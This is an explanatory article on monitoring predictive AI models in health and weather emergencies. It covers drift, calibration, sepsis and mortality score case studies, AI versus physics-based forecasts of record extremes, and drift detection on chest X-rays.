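# Monitoring AI models, having experts check them and communicating their uncertainty during an emergency

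## What does it mean to monitor and check an AI model during an emergency?

Hospitals, public health agencies and weather services use AI models to estimate things that nobody can observe yet, such as which patients will get worse, how many beds a region will need in three weeks, or where a storm will come ashore. Developers fit such a model to past records, and the model applies the patterns in those records to new cases. Monitoring means continuing to check whether those patterns still hold for as long as the model is in use. Expert review means that a qualified person checks an output before anyone acts on it. Both are good practice at any time, but they matter more and are harder to do in an emergency, because an epidemic or a disaster changes the conditions that the model learned from and delays the evidence that would reveal the change.

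There are roughly three kinds of models in emergency use. One is the hospital risk score, which gives each patient a probability of some event. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes a score called Control Tower, which runs on all inpatients at two Mayo Clinic hospitals in Minnesota. It uses 126 features, such as laboratory values and vital signs, to estimate who will need palliative care. Another kind is the forecast of an epidemic or a storm, which gives a quantity for a place and a date. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) documents 15 epidemic reports that New Zealand's health ministry received between June and October 2025. Each report gave growth rates for cases and hospital admissions and, where available,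 a forecast for the next 28 days.

The newest kind is the language model that drafts a briefing. Jay Varma, an epidemiologist who has managed responses to health emergencies, argues in Healthbeat's *How AI can help strengthen emergency response to public health threats* that such a model could turn emails, meeting notes and shared files into a situation report for elected officials. He adds that a skilled person must always revise the text, because these systems sometimes invent information. No single later outcome proves a briefing right or wrong, so most of the measures below fit risk scores and forecasts better. The basic check for a briefing is a person comparing the text with its sources.

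### From data to decision

*Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making* (Campbell, Oyefolu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical state health department that forecasts its need for intensive care beds two to four weeks ahead during an influenza season. This section adds some invented figures to that scenario and follows a single prediction from start to finish.

On Monday morning the state's emergency operations centre receives the hospitals' admission counts up to Sunday. The model uses them to forecast that 140 intensive care beds will be occupied in the northern region in three weeks' time. This single number is a point estimate. The model also gives a 95% prediction interval of 90 to 210 beds, a range that should contain the true number 95 times in 100. An epidemiologist compares the forecast with other sources and passes it on, corrects it or holds it back.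 The governor's office reads it in the daily situation report and decides whether to activate surge plans, transfer patients and send mobile medical units north. Three weeks later somebody counts the occupied beds. That count is the label, the true outcome used to check the prediction, and the time between prediction and count is the label delay.

Someone can monitor the incoming data, the model's outputs and, finally, the labels. Monitoring the data catches faults unrelated to patients. At Mayo, Faust and colleagues saw troponin tests (blood tests for heart damage) gradually decline in their model's inputs and traced this to a new laboratory code missing from the training data.

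Experts review the model's outputs before anyone acts on them. Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine did not flag. If they check only the outputs that seem doubtful, they also cannot learn how often the confident ones are wrong. The agency therefore needs an audit sample, a random selection of outputs that experts check regardless of the model's confidence. Somebody also has to decide in advance on a fallback, the procedure that staff use when they pause the model, which may be a simpler rule or unaided judgement. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020.

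Communicating uncertainty is part of the step between the reviewer and the governor's office. If the situation report gives "140 beds" but leaves out "90 to 210", even careful monitoring earlier in the process will not help the person who has to decide.

In Campbell and colleagues' hypothetical scenario, a more severe influenza strain appears in mid-season, the model underestimates admissions, and the reviewers notice within 48 hours. That figure is part of the scenario rather than a measurement, so whether real reviewers are that quick would need to be tested.

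### Three forms of drift

After a model goes into use, the data it receives can change, and so can the relationship between those data and the outcome. Either change is called drift. In this section, X stands for the inputs (age, temperature, test results) and Y for the outcome (sepsis or no sepsis). *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) classifies drift by which probability changes and which stays the same.

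In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes, while P(Y|X), the chance of the outcome for a patient with given inputs, stays the same. Suppose an outbreak on university campuses fills an emergency department with twenty-year-olds, and the hospital's model was trained mostly on elderly patients. A young patient with a given set of readings has the same risk as before the outbreak, but the model's estimate may be poor because its training data included few such patients.

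In label shift, the frequency of the outcome, P(Y), changes, while the symptoms seen in patients with and without the disease, P(X|Y), stay the same. The standard example is an outbreak that multiplies the number of infected patients. The risk for a patient with given symptoms also changes, and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) warns against assuming otherwise. Suppose a pattern of symptoms is four times as common among patients with the disease as among those without it. If one patient in ten has the disease, the odds of disease are 1 to 9 before considering symptoms, and by Bayes' rule they are 4 to 9 for a patient with the pattern, a risk of 31%. If the outbreak raises the share to one in five, the odds are 1 to 4 before considering symptoms and 4 to 4 after, a risk of 50%, but a model trained before the outbreak still gives 31%.

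Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), the link between the signs and the outcome. The severe influenza strain is an example. Last winter, a sixty-year-old with a fever and a given oxygen level was likely to go home, but this winter a sixty-year-old with the same signs is likely to need a hospital bed.

Label shift and concept shift both make the stated risks wrong, but they need different corrections. In the outbreak example, every patient's odds rise by the same factor, 2.25, so changing one number in the model would correct all the risks. Under concept shift, the error can differ from patient to patient, so no single change would correct them all. Real emergencies mix all three forms of shift.

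Terminology also varies between papers. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses "concept drift" to mean the effect of changing inputs on a model's performance, rather than a change in P(Y|X).

### Right order, wrong risk

Discrimination and calibration are two separate qualities of a risk score. Discrimination is the score's ability to rank patients who have the event above patients who do not. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the event than to a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a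 score is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients with a stated risk of 10% have the event.

The two can diverge completely. The example below shows a made-up ward of 300 patients, in three equal groups, before and during an epidemic that doubles everyone's true risk.

| Group of 100 patients | Risk the model gives | Events before the epidemic | Events during the epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 5 | 10 |
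| Middle | 10% | 10 | 20 |
| High | 20% | 20 | 40 |

Before the epidemic, the model is perfectly calibrated in each group. During the epidemic, it predicts 35 events on the ward but 70 occur, and each stated risk is half the true one. The model still ranks risks correctly, and its AUROC rises slightly, from 0.66 to 0.69, so anyone who monitored only AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

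Suppose the ward moves patients to close observation when their risk reaches 15%. Only the high group qualifies by the model's estimates. But the middle group's true risk is 20%, so 100 patients who should be moved to close observation are not, and 20 of them have the event.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of the same point using ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX has an AUROC of 0.91 on the paper's data. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but no woman would then reach the 10% threshold often recommended for advanced surgery.

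*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British scores for heart disease with nearly equal AUROC. At a 20% threshold, the well-calibrated score (AUROC 0.771) selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the other (AUROC 0.776), which overstated risk, selected 206.

Coverage is the counterpart of calibration for forecasts of quantities. It is the share of outcomes that fall inside the prediction intervals. If an agency issues weekly 95% intervals for 20 regions over five weeks, about 95 of the 100 intervals should contain the actual count. If only 70 do, coverage is 70%, and officials have been planning with far more confidence than the forecasts warranted. The intervals also have to be narrow enough to use, since an interval from zero to ten thousand beds would nearly always contain the actual number.

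### What an emergency changes

Much of the drift that hospitals meet in routine use is slow enough for a team to keep up with by checking its model every few months. An outbreak or an evacuation can change which patients arrive within days, leaving hardly any cases from the new conditions to check the model against. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without for a precise calibration curve. The invented ward above has 70 events, twice as many as the model predicted. That is enough to show that the model underestimates risk overall, but not enough to show much about where along the scale of risk the errors lie.

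The data also arrive late and then change. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) explains that observed trends trail infections by days to weeks, because it takes time for infected people to develop symptoms, be tested or admitted to hospital, and appear in a database. The New Zealand report of 1 August 2025 used influenza data that ended on 19 July. Its 28-day forecast started from that date, so 13 days had passed before the ministry could read it.

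Incomplete data can make cases appear to be falling when they are not. *Surveillance of severe acute respiratory infections using ICD-10 diagnosis codes* reports that Denmark's weekly counts of severe respiratory infections were only 41% to 62% complete one day after the week's data closed, 87% to 93% complete after eight days, and 96% to 99% complete after 29. The one-day figures missed a real increase between two weeks of the 2023 season. *An application of nowcasting methods* reports a similar effect for norovirus in England, where about a fifth of each week's cases were reported the following week, so the latest trend appeared to decline. This error is especially serious when a minister needs to know whether a wave has peaked.

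Revisions change proportions less predictably than counts. *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* points out that a proportion such as the share of insurance claims with a positive COVID-19 test can rise or fall when revised, because data for the numerator and denominator arrive at different speeds.

Revisions also affect the labels. With delays like Denmark's, a three-week forecast would have a nearly complete label only after about 50 days, and a forecast that looks wrong against the first count may turn out right against the final one. Researchers who test a model on old epidemics using the corrected figures give it information that no forecaster had at the time. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) traces one apparent gain over earlier forecasts to this mistake.

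Public health agencies are short of both time and staff during an emergency. Varma writes that incident management meetings may take place as often as every eight hours, and that existing staff shortages get worse. The epidemiologist who could check a forecast is probably also investigating the outbreak, so checking it takes time away from the response. A plan that assumes an expert will study every output may fail within the first week.

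Decisions made in an emergency are also harder to reverse. A hospital that overstaffs a ward on a normal day can correct the mistake the next day. It is harder for the state to undo moving patients to another city, and a mobile unit sent north cannot treat people in the south that night. When ventilators are scarce, a risk score may influence who gets one. Errors of the size in the table above would be a nuisance in routine planning, but in an emergency, discovering them later does not help the people they affected.

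Finally, people act on predictions, and their actions change what happens. An epidemic forecast that frightens people into staying at home lowers the peak it predicted, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the storm, so a forecaster can judge it by comparing the predicted track with the real one. Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, simulated this effect with a standard model of infection in which people reduce contact as the outlook worsens. When people responded quickly enough, reacting to current infections lowered the peak by about 8%, and reacting to a forecast of the peak lowered it by about 12%. Forecasts that were too high lowered the peak further, and forecasts that were too low made it higher. The percentages depend on the parameters they chose, and they assumed that people respond sensibly. Regardless of those choices,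 forecasts like these are hard to score, because if hospitals are not overwhelmed as predicted, the forecast may have been bad or it may have helped prevent that outcome.

The same thing can happen in medicine. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that reserves radiotherapy for cancer patients with the best predicted survival. The patients it turns away have fast-growing tumours, which respond best to radiotherapy. Without treatment they die sooner, as the model predicted, and its AUROC goes up. The paper also proves, for a simplified setting, that a model which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatment is useless for that choice, since it cannot have changed anybody's outcome. Measured accuracy can therefore fall when a model is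 helping and hold steady when it is doing harm. To tell which is happening, whoever monitors the model needs a record of what people did after seeing each prediction, as well as the outcomes.

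## What happens to a model's accuracy when a crisis strikes?

The effect of a crisis on accuracy differs from model to model. During COVID-19, some hospital models ranked patients as well as before, while others ranked them worse. The best-known failure of the period may not have been a loss of accuracy. In weather forecasting, researchers disagree about whether AI models do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking events, and much of the dispute is about how to score a forecast.

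### The sepsis alerts of spring 2020

The Epic Sepsis Model is a commercial risk score that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. Andrew Wong and colleagues counted the alerts in four health systems before and after each system's first COVID-19 case, and published the results in 2021 as *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. They counted at most one alert per patient per day.

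The share of patients who generated an alert each day rose from 9.4% (953 of 10,159) three weeks before the first case to 20.5% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after it. Part of this increase occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the number of patients had fallen by 35%. If the alerts had stayed at 953 a day, the drop in patients would have raised the share to 14.4%. The drop accounts for 5.0 of the 11.2 percentage points, and the 410 extra alerts a day account for the other 6.2.

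This split assumes that the patients who stayed away would not have triggered alerts. If they had been typical patients, their absence would have cut alerts to about 620 a day, leaving a much larger increase to explain. The timing suggests that both things happened. Two weeks after the first case, the census had dropped to 6,861, while alerts had risen only to 1,042. By the fifth week, the census had barely changed further, but alerts had reached 1,504.

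Wong and colleagues found a heavier burden of alerts, but their figures cannot show that the model made more errors because they did not measure whether the alerts were correct. The patients who remained in hospital were sicker on average, so an accurate score would have risen too. Michigan may still have been right to pause the model. Even correct alerts can disrupt a short-staffed ward, and hospitals had designed many of their responses to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections rather than COVID-19.

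### Why measures of the same model disagree

Other researchers did compare predictions with outcomes. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates for more than five million primary care patients to estimate each patient's chance of entering hospital or dying within 90 days. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), examines an algorithm that predicts death among patients with cancer.

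Two German studies simulated deployment by training models on older records and applying them to newer ones. In *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024) built 269 models that predict death in hospital after surgery in Munich. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) covers delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at a community hospital and at a specialist heart and diabetes centre. The table gives the main results, using sepsis as the example for the second study's three conditions.

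| Model and periods compared | Frequency of the outcome | AUROC | Another measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' risk score, 2016 and 2020 | 3.8%, then 3.0% | Stable | Flagged patients who had the event: 18.3%, then 14.3% |
| Death after surgery, January–March and April–May 2020 | 1.0%, then 1.0% | 0.92, then 0.87 | Area under the precision-recall curve: 0.22, then 0.07 |
| Sepsis at the community hospital, 2018 and 2021 | 1.7%, then 1.7% | 0.96, then 0.96 | Patients with an alert: 11.9%, then 17.2% |
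| Sepsis at the specialist centre, 2019 and 2021 | 3.7%, then 3.9% | 0.97, then 0.98 | Patients with an alert: 12.8%, then 12.8% |

The veterans' score's positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who go on to have the event) fell because hospital admissions and deaths became less frequent, while its sensitivity (the share of patients with the event whom it flagged) held. The Veterans Health Administration converts each risk into a percentile and treats the top tenth of patients as high-risk, so it always flags about the same number of people. Positive predictive value equals sensitivity multiplied by the frequency of the event and divided by the share of patients flagged, so it falls when events become rarer, even if sensitivity stays the same.

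For 2016 this gives a positive predictive value of 48.4% × 3.76% ÷ 9.99%, or 18.2%. If sensitivity had stayed at 48.4% while the event became rarer, the value for 2020 would have been 14.4%, almost exactly what Kolla and colleagues reported. The score was nearly as good as in 2016 at picking out patients who would have the event, but there were fewer of them, so staff working through the high-risk list would have seen more patients who did not need their help.

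Overall accuracy did not reflect this. The score classified 89.87% of all patients correctly in both years, because false positives rose by 0.40 percentage points and false negatives fell by the same amount. A rule that flagged nobody would have been 97% accurate in 2020. Calibration did get worse. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both years, but by 2020 this overstated the actual risk by about a quarter, and the researchers found the score miscalibrated among the patients with the highest predicted risk.

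It is less clear how much of the decline was due to COVID-19. Kolla and colleagues compared 2016 with 2018 to measure gradual drift, and 2019 with 2020 to measure the effect of the pandemic. The largest drop came between those two comparisons, when the frequency of the event fell from 3.89% for the 2018 scores to 3.13% for the 2019 scores. The 90-day outcomes for the 2019 scores were complete by March 2020, when the pandemic was only beginning to fill American hospitals. The positive predictive value fell by 4.0 points over the whole period but by only 1.4 points in the pandemic comparison. Better data or new diagnostic criteria, which the paper lists among the things that can change outcome rates, may fit the timing better than the pandemic does.

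The researchers also found that 19 inputs had shifted, including office visits, telehealth use, days in hospital and laboratory results. Retraining the score without those inputs did not reduce the drift, as we would expect if the main cause was that the outcome had become rarer.

At the German community hospital, the share of patients with an alert rose by 45% between 2018 and 2021, although neither the frequency of sepsis nor the AUROC changed. This can happen because scores that all drift upwards keep their order, and therefore the same AUROC, while more of them cross a fixed threshold. Patient records at this hospital had come to contain more observations, which the researchers think probably pushed the scores up. The rise began in 2019, before the pandemic. Even if the alerts had caught every case of sepsis, at most 14% of alerts could have been correct in 2018, and at most 10% in 2021.

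*Longitudinal Model Shifts* nevertheless concludes that the models remained as useful as before. The researchers based this on net benefit, which counts the correctly flagged patients and subtracts the false alerts, each given a smaller weight of p/(1 − p), where p is the risk at which the model issues an alert. For sepsis at the community hospital, p was 2.67%, so one detected case counted as much as 36 false alerts. With that weighting, the five extra alerts per 100 patients matter about as much as one more missed case among 700 patients. A nurse who has to answer the alerts might weigh them differently. Before comparing net benefit, the researchers also equalised the frequency of each condition across the years, which removes the kind of change that affected the veterans' score. Several of them work for Dedalus HealthCare, whose models they tested.

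### Worse ranking at an unchanged death rate

About 1% of surgical patients in Munich died in both periods, so a change in the death rate does not explain the models' decline. A precision-recall curve plots positive predictive value against sensitivity at every threshold, and the area under it for a model that guesses at random equals the frequency of the outcome, here about 0.01. The models' average area therefore fell from roughly 22 times that of random guessing to 7 times, and the lower AUROC confirms that they became worse at ranking patients by risk.

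The best models relied on age and a blood marker of inflammation, but also on the number of units of red blood cells that doctors had ordered and the number of specialist consultations before surgery. These last two depend on the hospital's practices as much as on the patient's condition. Between the two test periods, the share of patients with an order for blood rose from 31% to 38%, and the median number of consultations rose from two to three. An order for blood may therefore have become a less reliable sign that a patient was in danger.

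Kagerbauer and colleagues tried to prevent the decline by giving recent patients more weight, training only on the last six months before the pandemic, and rescaling the numerical inputs. None of the three methods worked, which is unsurprising because reweighting records from before the pandemic can't add information about what the pandemic changed.

The size of the drop is uncertain because only 22 of the 2,251 patients in the pandemic test set died. The paper's very small p-values come from treating the 269 models as the sample, but all 269 were tested on the same 22 deaths, so a few unusual cases would have made them all look worse. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (Andonov, Ulm and colleagues, 2023) studied the same hospital over a longer period and reported intervals for each result. Its main model, a set of decision trees, had an AUROC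 of 0.951 before the pandemic (95% interval 0.941 to 0.962) and 0.914 in the first wave (0.871 to 0.957). A real decline is likely, but the intervals overlap.

The same model then recovered without retraining. Its AUROC was 0.931 in the summer of 2020 and 0.944 in the second wave, as the mix of operations partly returned to normal. When Andonov and colleagues retrained their models with first-wave data included, the new versions did worse that summer than the originals. One neural network's AUROC was 0.747 after retraining, compared with 0.907 for the original. They concluded that hospitals should not retrain too early on a change that may pass. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because first-wave patients made up only 2% of the new training data. The retrained network also already did worse on its own held-out patients, 98% of whom dated from before the pandemic, so the retraining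 may have gone wrong for reasons unrelated to the first wave.

### Weather beyond the record

Physics-based weather models calculate how the atmosphere will change by solving equations of motion. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (*Science Advances*, April 2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested how well models forecast weather more extreme than anything in the training data for a given place.

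Researchers compared three AI weather models from 2022 and 2023, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the physics-based high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They divided the world's land into grid cells and found each cell's record heat, cold and wind for each calendar month over the years 1979 to 2017, the period on which most of the AI models were trained. They then collected every case in 2020 that broke one of these records: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. One heatwave can account for many of these cases because it covers many cells.

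Across all weather in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (the time between the forecast and the event). The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft ceiling near the highest value in the training data. The same pattern appeared in 2018.

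Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a failure of extrapolation. A neural network interpolates between its training examples and has little to guide it outside their range, whereas the equations in a physics-based model work the same way when conditions exceed past records. The researchers cite an AI model that forecast tropical cyclones much better once its training data included them. But they also note that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because its global training data included similar weather from other regions.

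*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. Developers usually train models like these three to minimise squared error, and the forecast that does so is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the record in a town is 40 °C, and tomorrow has an 80% chance of reaching 38 °C and a 20% chance of reaching 43 °C. The best forecast by this measure is 39 °C, which is 4 °C too low if the record is broken. Errors would therefore grow on more extreme records even if the model could extrapolate perfectly.

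Averaging explains why the AI forecasts fall short of records, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES does better on them. In the example, a single simulation picked at random from the same possibilities would show 38 °C four times out of five. Its mean squared error on record days would be 20, compared with 16 for the average. To do better than the average, HRES must either contain more information about the coming event or forecast extremes more often than they occur.

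*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the counts needed to check this. One of its authors is also first author on the *Science Advances* paper. The table converts its results for 2022 into numbers per 100 heat records that occurred, pooled over forecasts from one to ten days ahead. Aurora is another AI model.

| Model | Records forecast correctly | Records missed | False alarms |
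|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES missed the fewest heat records but forecast about 50% more than occurred. It caught 26 more than Aurora and raised 88 more false alarms. If these were the only two choices, HRES would be better for anyone for whom a missed record does more harm than about 3.3 false alarms. That may well include a city deciding whether to open cooling centres. For cold and wind, HRES forecast roughly the right number of records and still missed fewer than the AI models, so a tendency to forecast extremes cannot fully explain its advantage.

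Scores calculated only on days when a record fell ignore false alarms and favour HRES. Biegert and colleagues also used a score that can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss, and HRES came last on it at longer lead times. When they separated calibration from discrimination, they found that all four models were roughly equally informative about which records would fall. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) goes further and finds that, after statistical correction, GraphCast and FuXi are the most informative in most settings. This result shows the forecasts' potential, but an agency could not have applied the correction at the time because it uses the same outcomes on which the forecasts are scored.

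Newer AI systems avoid the averaging problem by producing an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible weather. Zhang and colleagues expected these systems to have similar trouble with records, and have since told Physics World that they are testing them. Two preprints from October 2026 suggest that the problem is smaller than they expected. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues examined forecasts of heat records in 2022, made up to five days ahead. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for the AI ensemble WeatherNext 2.

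A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's complete misses to between 9% and 16%, so weather services could have avoided most of them without AI. But the corrected ensemble forecast records too often, and the AI ensembles still did better on scores that count both misses and false alarms.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on forecasts up to ten days ahead. The AI ensembles beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every lead time, but their advantage on wind shrank for more extreme records and longer lead times. Wessel and colleagues found that the physics-based ensemble forecast heat records too rarely, whereas Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast extreme heat records too often. The two teams checked the forecasts mainly against different reconstructions of the actual weather, and Van Velthoven and colleagues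 show that changing the reconstruction can reverse a ranking. Both studies are preprints and cover only one year. The general claim that AI models fail when conditions exceed past records no longer looks safe for heat, but it remains a serious concern for wind.

When a tropical cyclone intensifies rapidly, meaning that its sustained winds strengthen by at least 30 knots (about 35 miles per hour) within a day, people have little time to evacuate. In a presentation in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues summarised earlier comparisons in which AI models forecast the tracks of tropical cyclones more accurately than HRES but had larger intensity errors than operational physics-based forecasts. This is plausible because a storm's track depends on broad winds, which averaging largely preserves, while its strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around the eye. The models' grid cells, about 28 kilometres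 wide at the equator, are coarse for such a narrow ring, and averaging over slightly different positions of the ring lowers its peak winds. The comparisons covered intensity in general, so they are only indirect evidence about rapid intensification.

### What decides whether a crisis harms a model

Inputs that reflect how an institution works are probably more fragile than inputs that describe a disease. *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* reports on a lung cancer model that uses only information available at diagnosis. The pandemic delayed treatment and changed surgical practice, but the model had an AUROC of 0.840 on later patients, and its predicted risks still matched the death rates without correction. Within a year, 1.9% of patients in the lowest tenth of predicted risk died, compared with 81.8% in the highest tenth. This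 study differs from the Munich studies in disease and design, so the contrast is suggestive at most. Removing the shifted inputs from the veterans' score did not help, which is another reason for caution.

The effect also depends on how staff use the model's output. If they act on every score above a fixed threshold, a sicker population produces more alerts just when staff are scarcest. If they act on a fixed share of patients, such as the highest-risk tenth, the workload stays constant but the errors change. Suppose an epidemic had doubled the frequency of the event among veterans in 2016 while sensitivity stayed the same. The positive predictive value would have doubled to about 36%, which looks like an improvement, but the number of patients who had the event without being flagged would also have doubled, from about 108,000 to 217,000.

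Even a model trained on data from a crisis can become less accurate as the crisis changes. *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests* describes a model that predicts death among COVID-19 patients. The model performed worse when it was trained on samples collected up to October 2020 and tested on those from November and December than when samples from all the months were randomly divided into training and test sets (P = 0.016). Treatments and the mix of patients can change during an epidemic, so a model trained on one phase may be out of date in the next.

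## How can degradation be detected before the outcomes are known?

The researchers who studied the veterans' score and the Munich models could look up who had died or entered hospital. A hospital in the first weeks of an epidemic does not yet know the outcomes of its newest patients, but it has their test results and the model's predictions for them. It can compare these with data from an earlier period when the model worked well, which can show within days or weeks that the data have changed. Without the outcomes, however, it cannot tell whether the model has become worse unless it assumes that something else has stayed the same.

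### Comparing recent patients with earlier ones

Staff first choose a reference period, a period of past use when they know the model performed acceptably. Hospitals usually can't obtain a commercial product's training data to use as the reference, so *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) uses cases from after deployment, on which the model performs as expected. The season matters too, because comparing January with July would mostly detect winter influenza.

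Next, they reduce each case to a smaller set of numbers. A chest X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 50,000 values, and random differences among so many would hide a real change. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images and rebuild them, can summarise each image in a few hundred numbers. A simpler option is to use the outputs of the monitored model, which might be 14 probabilities for each X-ray or a single risk score for each patient. Researchers call the use of outputs black-box shift detection, because it needs no access to the inside of the model.

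A two-sample test then compares the recent cases with the reference cases. It gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both groups came from the same population. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as a detected change.

Finally, someone has to judge whether the change matters. A low p-value is evidence that the data have changed, but the change may be harmless. The p-value also depends on the number of cases. Suppose the share of patients that a model flags rises from 17% to 18%. With 500 patients in each period, chance could easily explain the rise. With 40,000 in each, the test would almost always detect it, even though it would make no difference to how the ward is run.

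### Maximum mean discrepancy

Many drift studies use a test called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It rests on a simple idea: if two groups of patients come from the same population, a recent patient should resemble a reference patient as closely as two reference patients resemble each other. The formula is

MMD² = average of k(x, x′) + average of k(y, y′) − 2 × average of k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two different reference cases, y and y′ are two different recent cases, and k measures how similar a pair is. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the two cases and σ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Identical cases have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0.

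Suppose two reference patients have risk scores of 0.1 and 0.2, two recent patients have scores of 0.5 and 0.7, and σ is 0.2. The similarity is 0.88 for the reference pair and 0.61 for the recent pair, and it averages 0.13 over the four pairs with one patient from each group. MMD² is therefore 0.88 + 0.61 − 2 × 0.13, or 1.23.

To find out whether 1.23 is large, a computer pools the patients, divides them at random into two new groups and calculates MMD² again, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a value at least as large as the real one. Four patients can form two pairs in only three ways, and the real division gives the largest value of the three, so the p-value is one in three. Four patients are too few to rule out chance, even though the two pairs of scores look very different.

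Comparing the average scores would be easier, but it can miss important changes. If every patient used to score about 0.5, and now half score 0.1 and half score 0.9, the average is still about 0.5. MMD would detect this change, given enough patients.

### Chest X-rays in the first COVID-19 wave

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to 239,235 chest X-rays from 2016 to 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. The monitored model estimates the probability of each of 14 findings, such as pneumonia. The researchers represented each image by these 14 probabilities and 512 numbers from an autoencoder. They compared 500 images from one 30-day window with 500 from another, leaving 30 days between the windows. When the pandemic reduced the number of patients,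 they lengthened the windows until each contained 500 images.

The model's average AUROC across the findings barely changed when COVID-19 arrived. The two-sample test detected a change at the start of the first wave and another at the end, though with a delay. Some delay is unavoidable with this design, because ten days into an outbreak, two-thirds of the newest 30-day window still predates it. The moving windows also help to explain the second signal. Once both windows contain COVID-19 patients, the disease no longer distinguishes them, and they differ again when the wave ends. A hospital can make the signal last as long as the new conditions do by keeping its reference period fixed.

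Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect changes in the data. A hospital probably cares more about whether the change harmed the model, and the stable AUROC is only weak evidence that it did not. The researchers extracted their labels from radiologists' reports with software published in 2019, which had no category for COVID-19. An average over 14 findings can also hide a decline in one of them. When they simulated a change in the mix of hospital sites, the averaged measures changed by less than 3%, but the results for individual findings were more sensitive. This uncertainty supports their recommendation that, where labels are slow or expensive to obtain, staff should respond to a detected change by obtaining some and testing the model again.

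### What a small hospital can detect

The researchers also simulated milder changes by filling part of the recent sample with patients of one kind, such as men. With 500 images in each group, the p-value never fell below 0.1, however many men they added. With 4,000 images, it fell below 0.05 once the added men made up 40% of the recent sample. If half the patients were men to begin with, this would raise the total share of men to 70%.

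The test's sensitivity depended heavily on the kind of patient. With 4,000 images, it detected a change when there were 5% extra patients aged 18 to 35, but inpatients or patients over 65 had to be 30% extra. The researchers could not explain why. A hospital that has tested its monitor on one kind of change therefore cannot assume that the monitor works equally well on another.

Trillium collects about 4,000 usable images a month. A small hospital that takes 20 chest X-rays a day would need 200 days to collect as many, and a wave like that of spring 2020 would be over by then. It could collect 500 in 25 days. At Trillium, 500 images were enough to detect the arrival of COVID-19, but not a large shift in the ratio of men to women.

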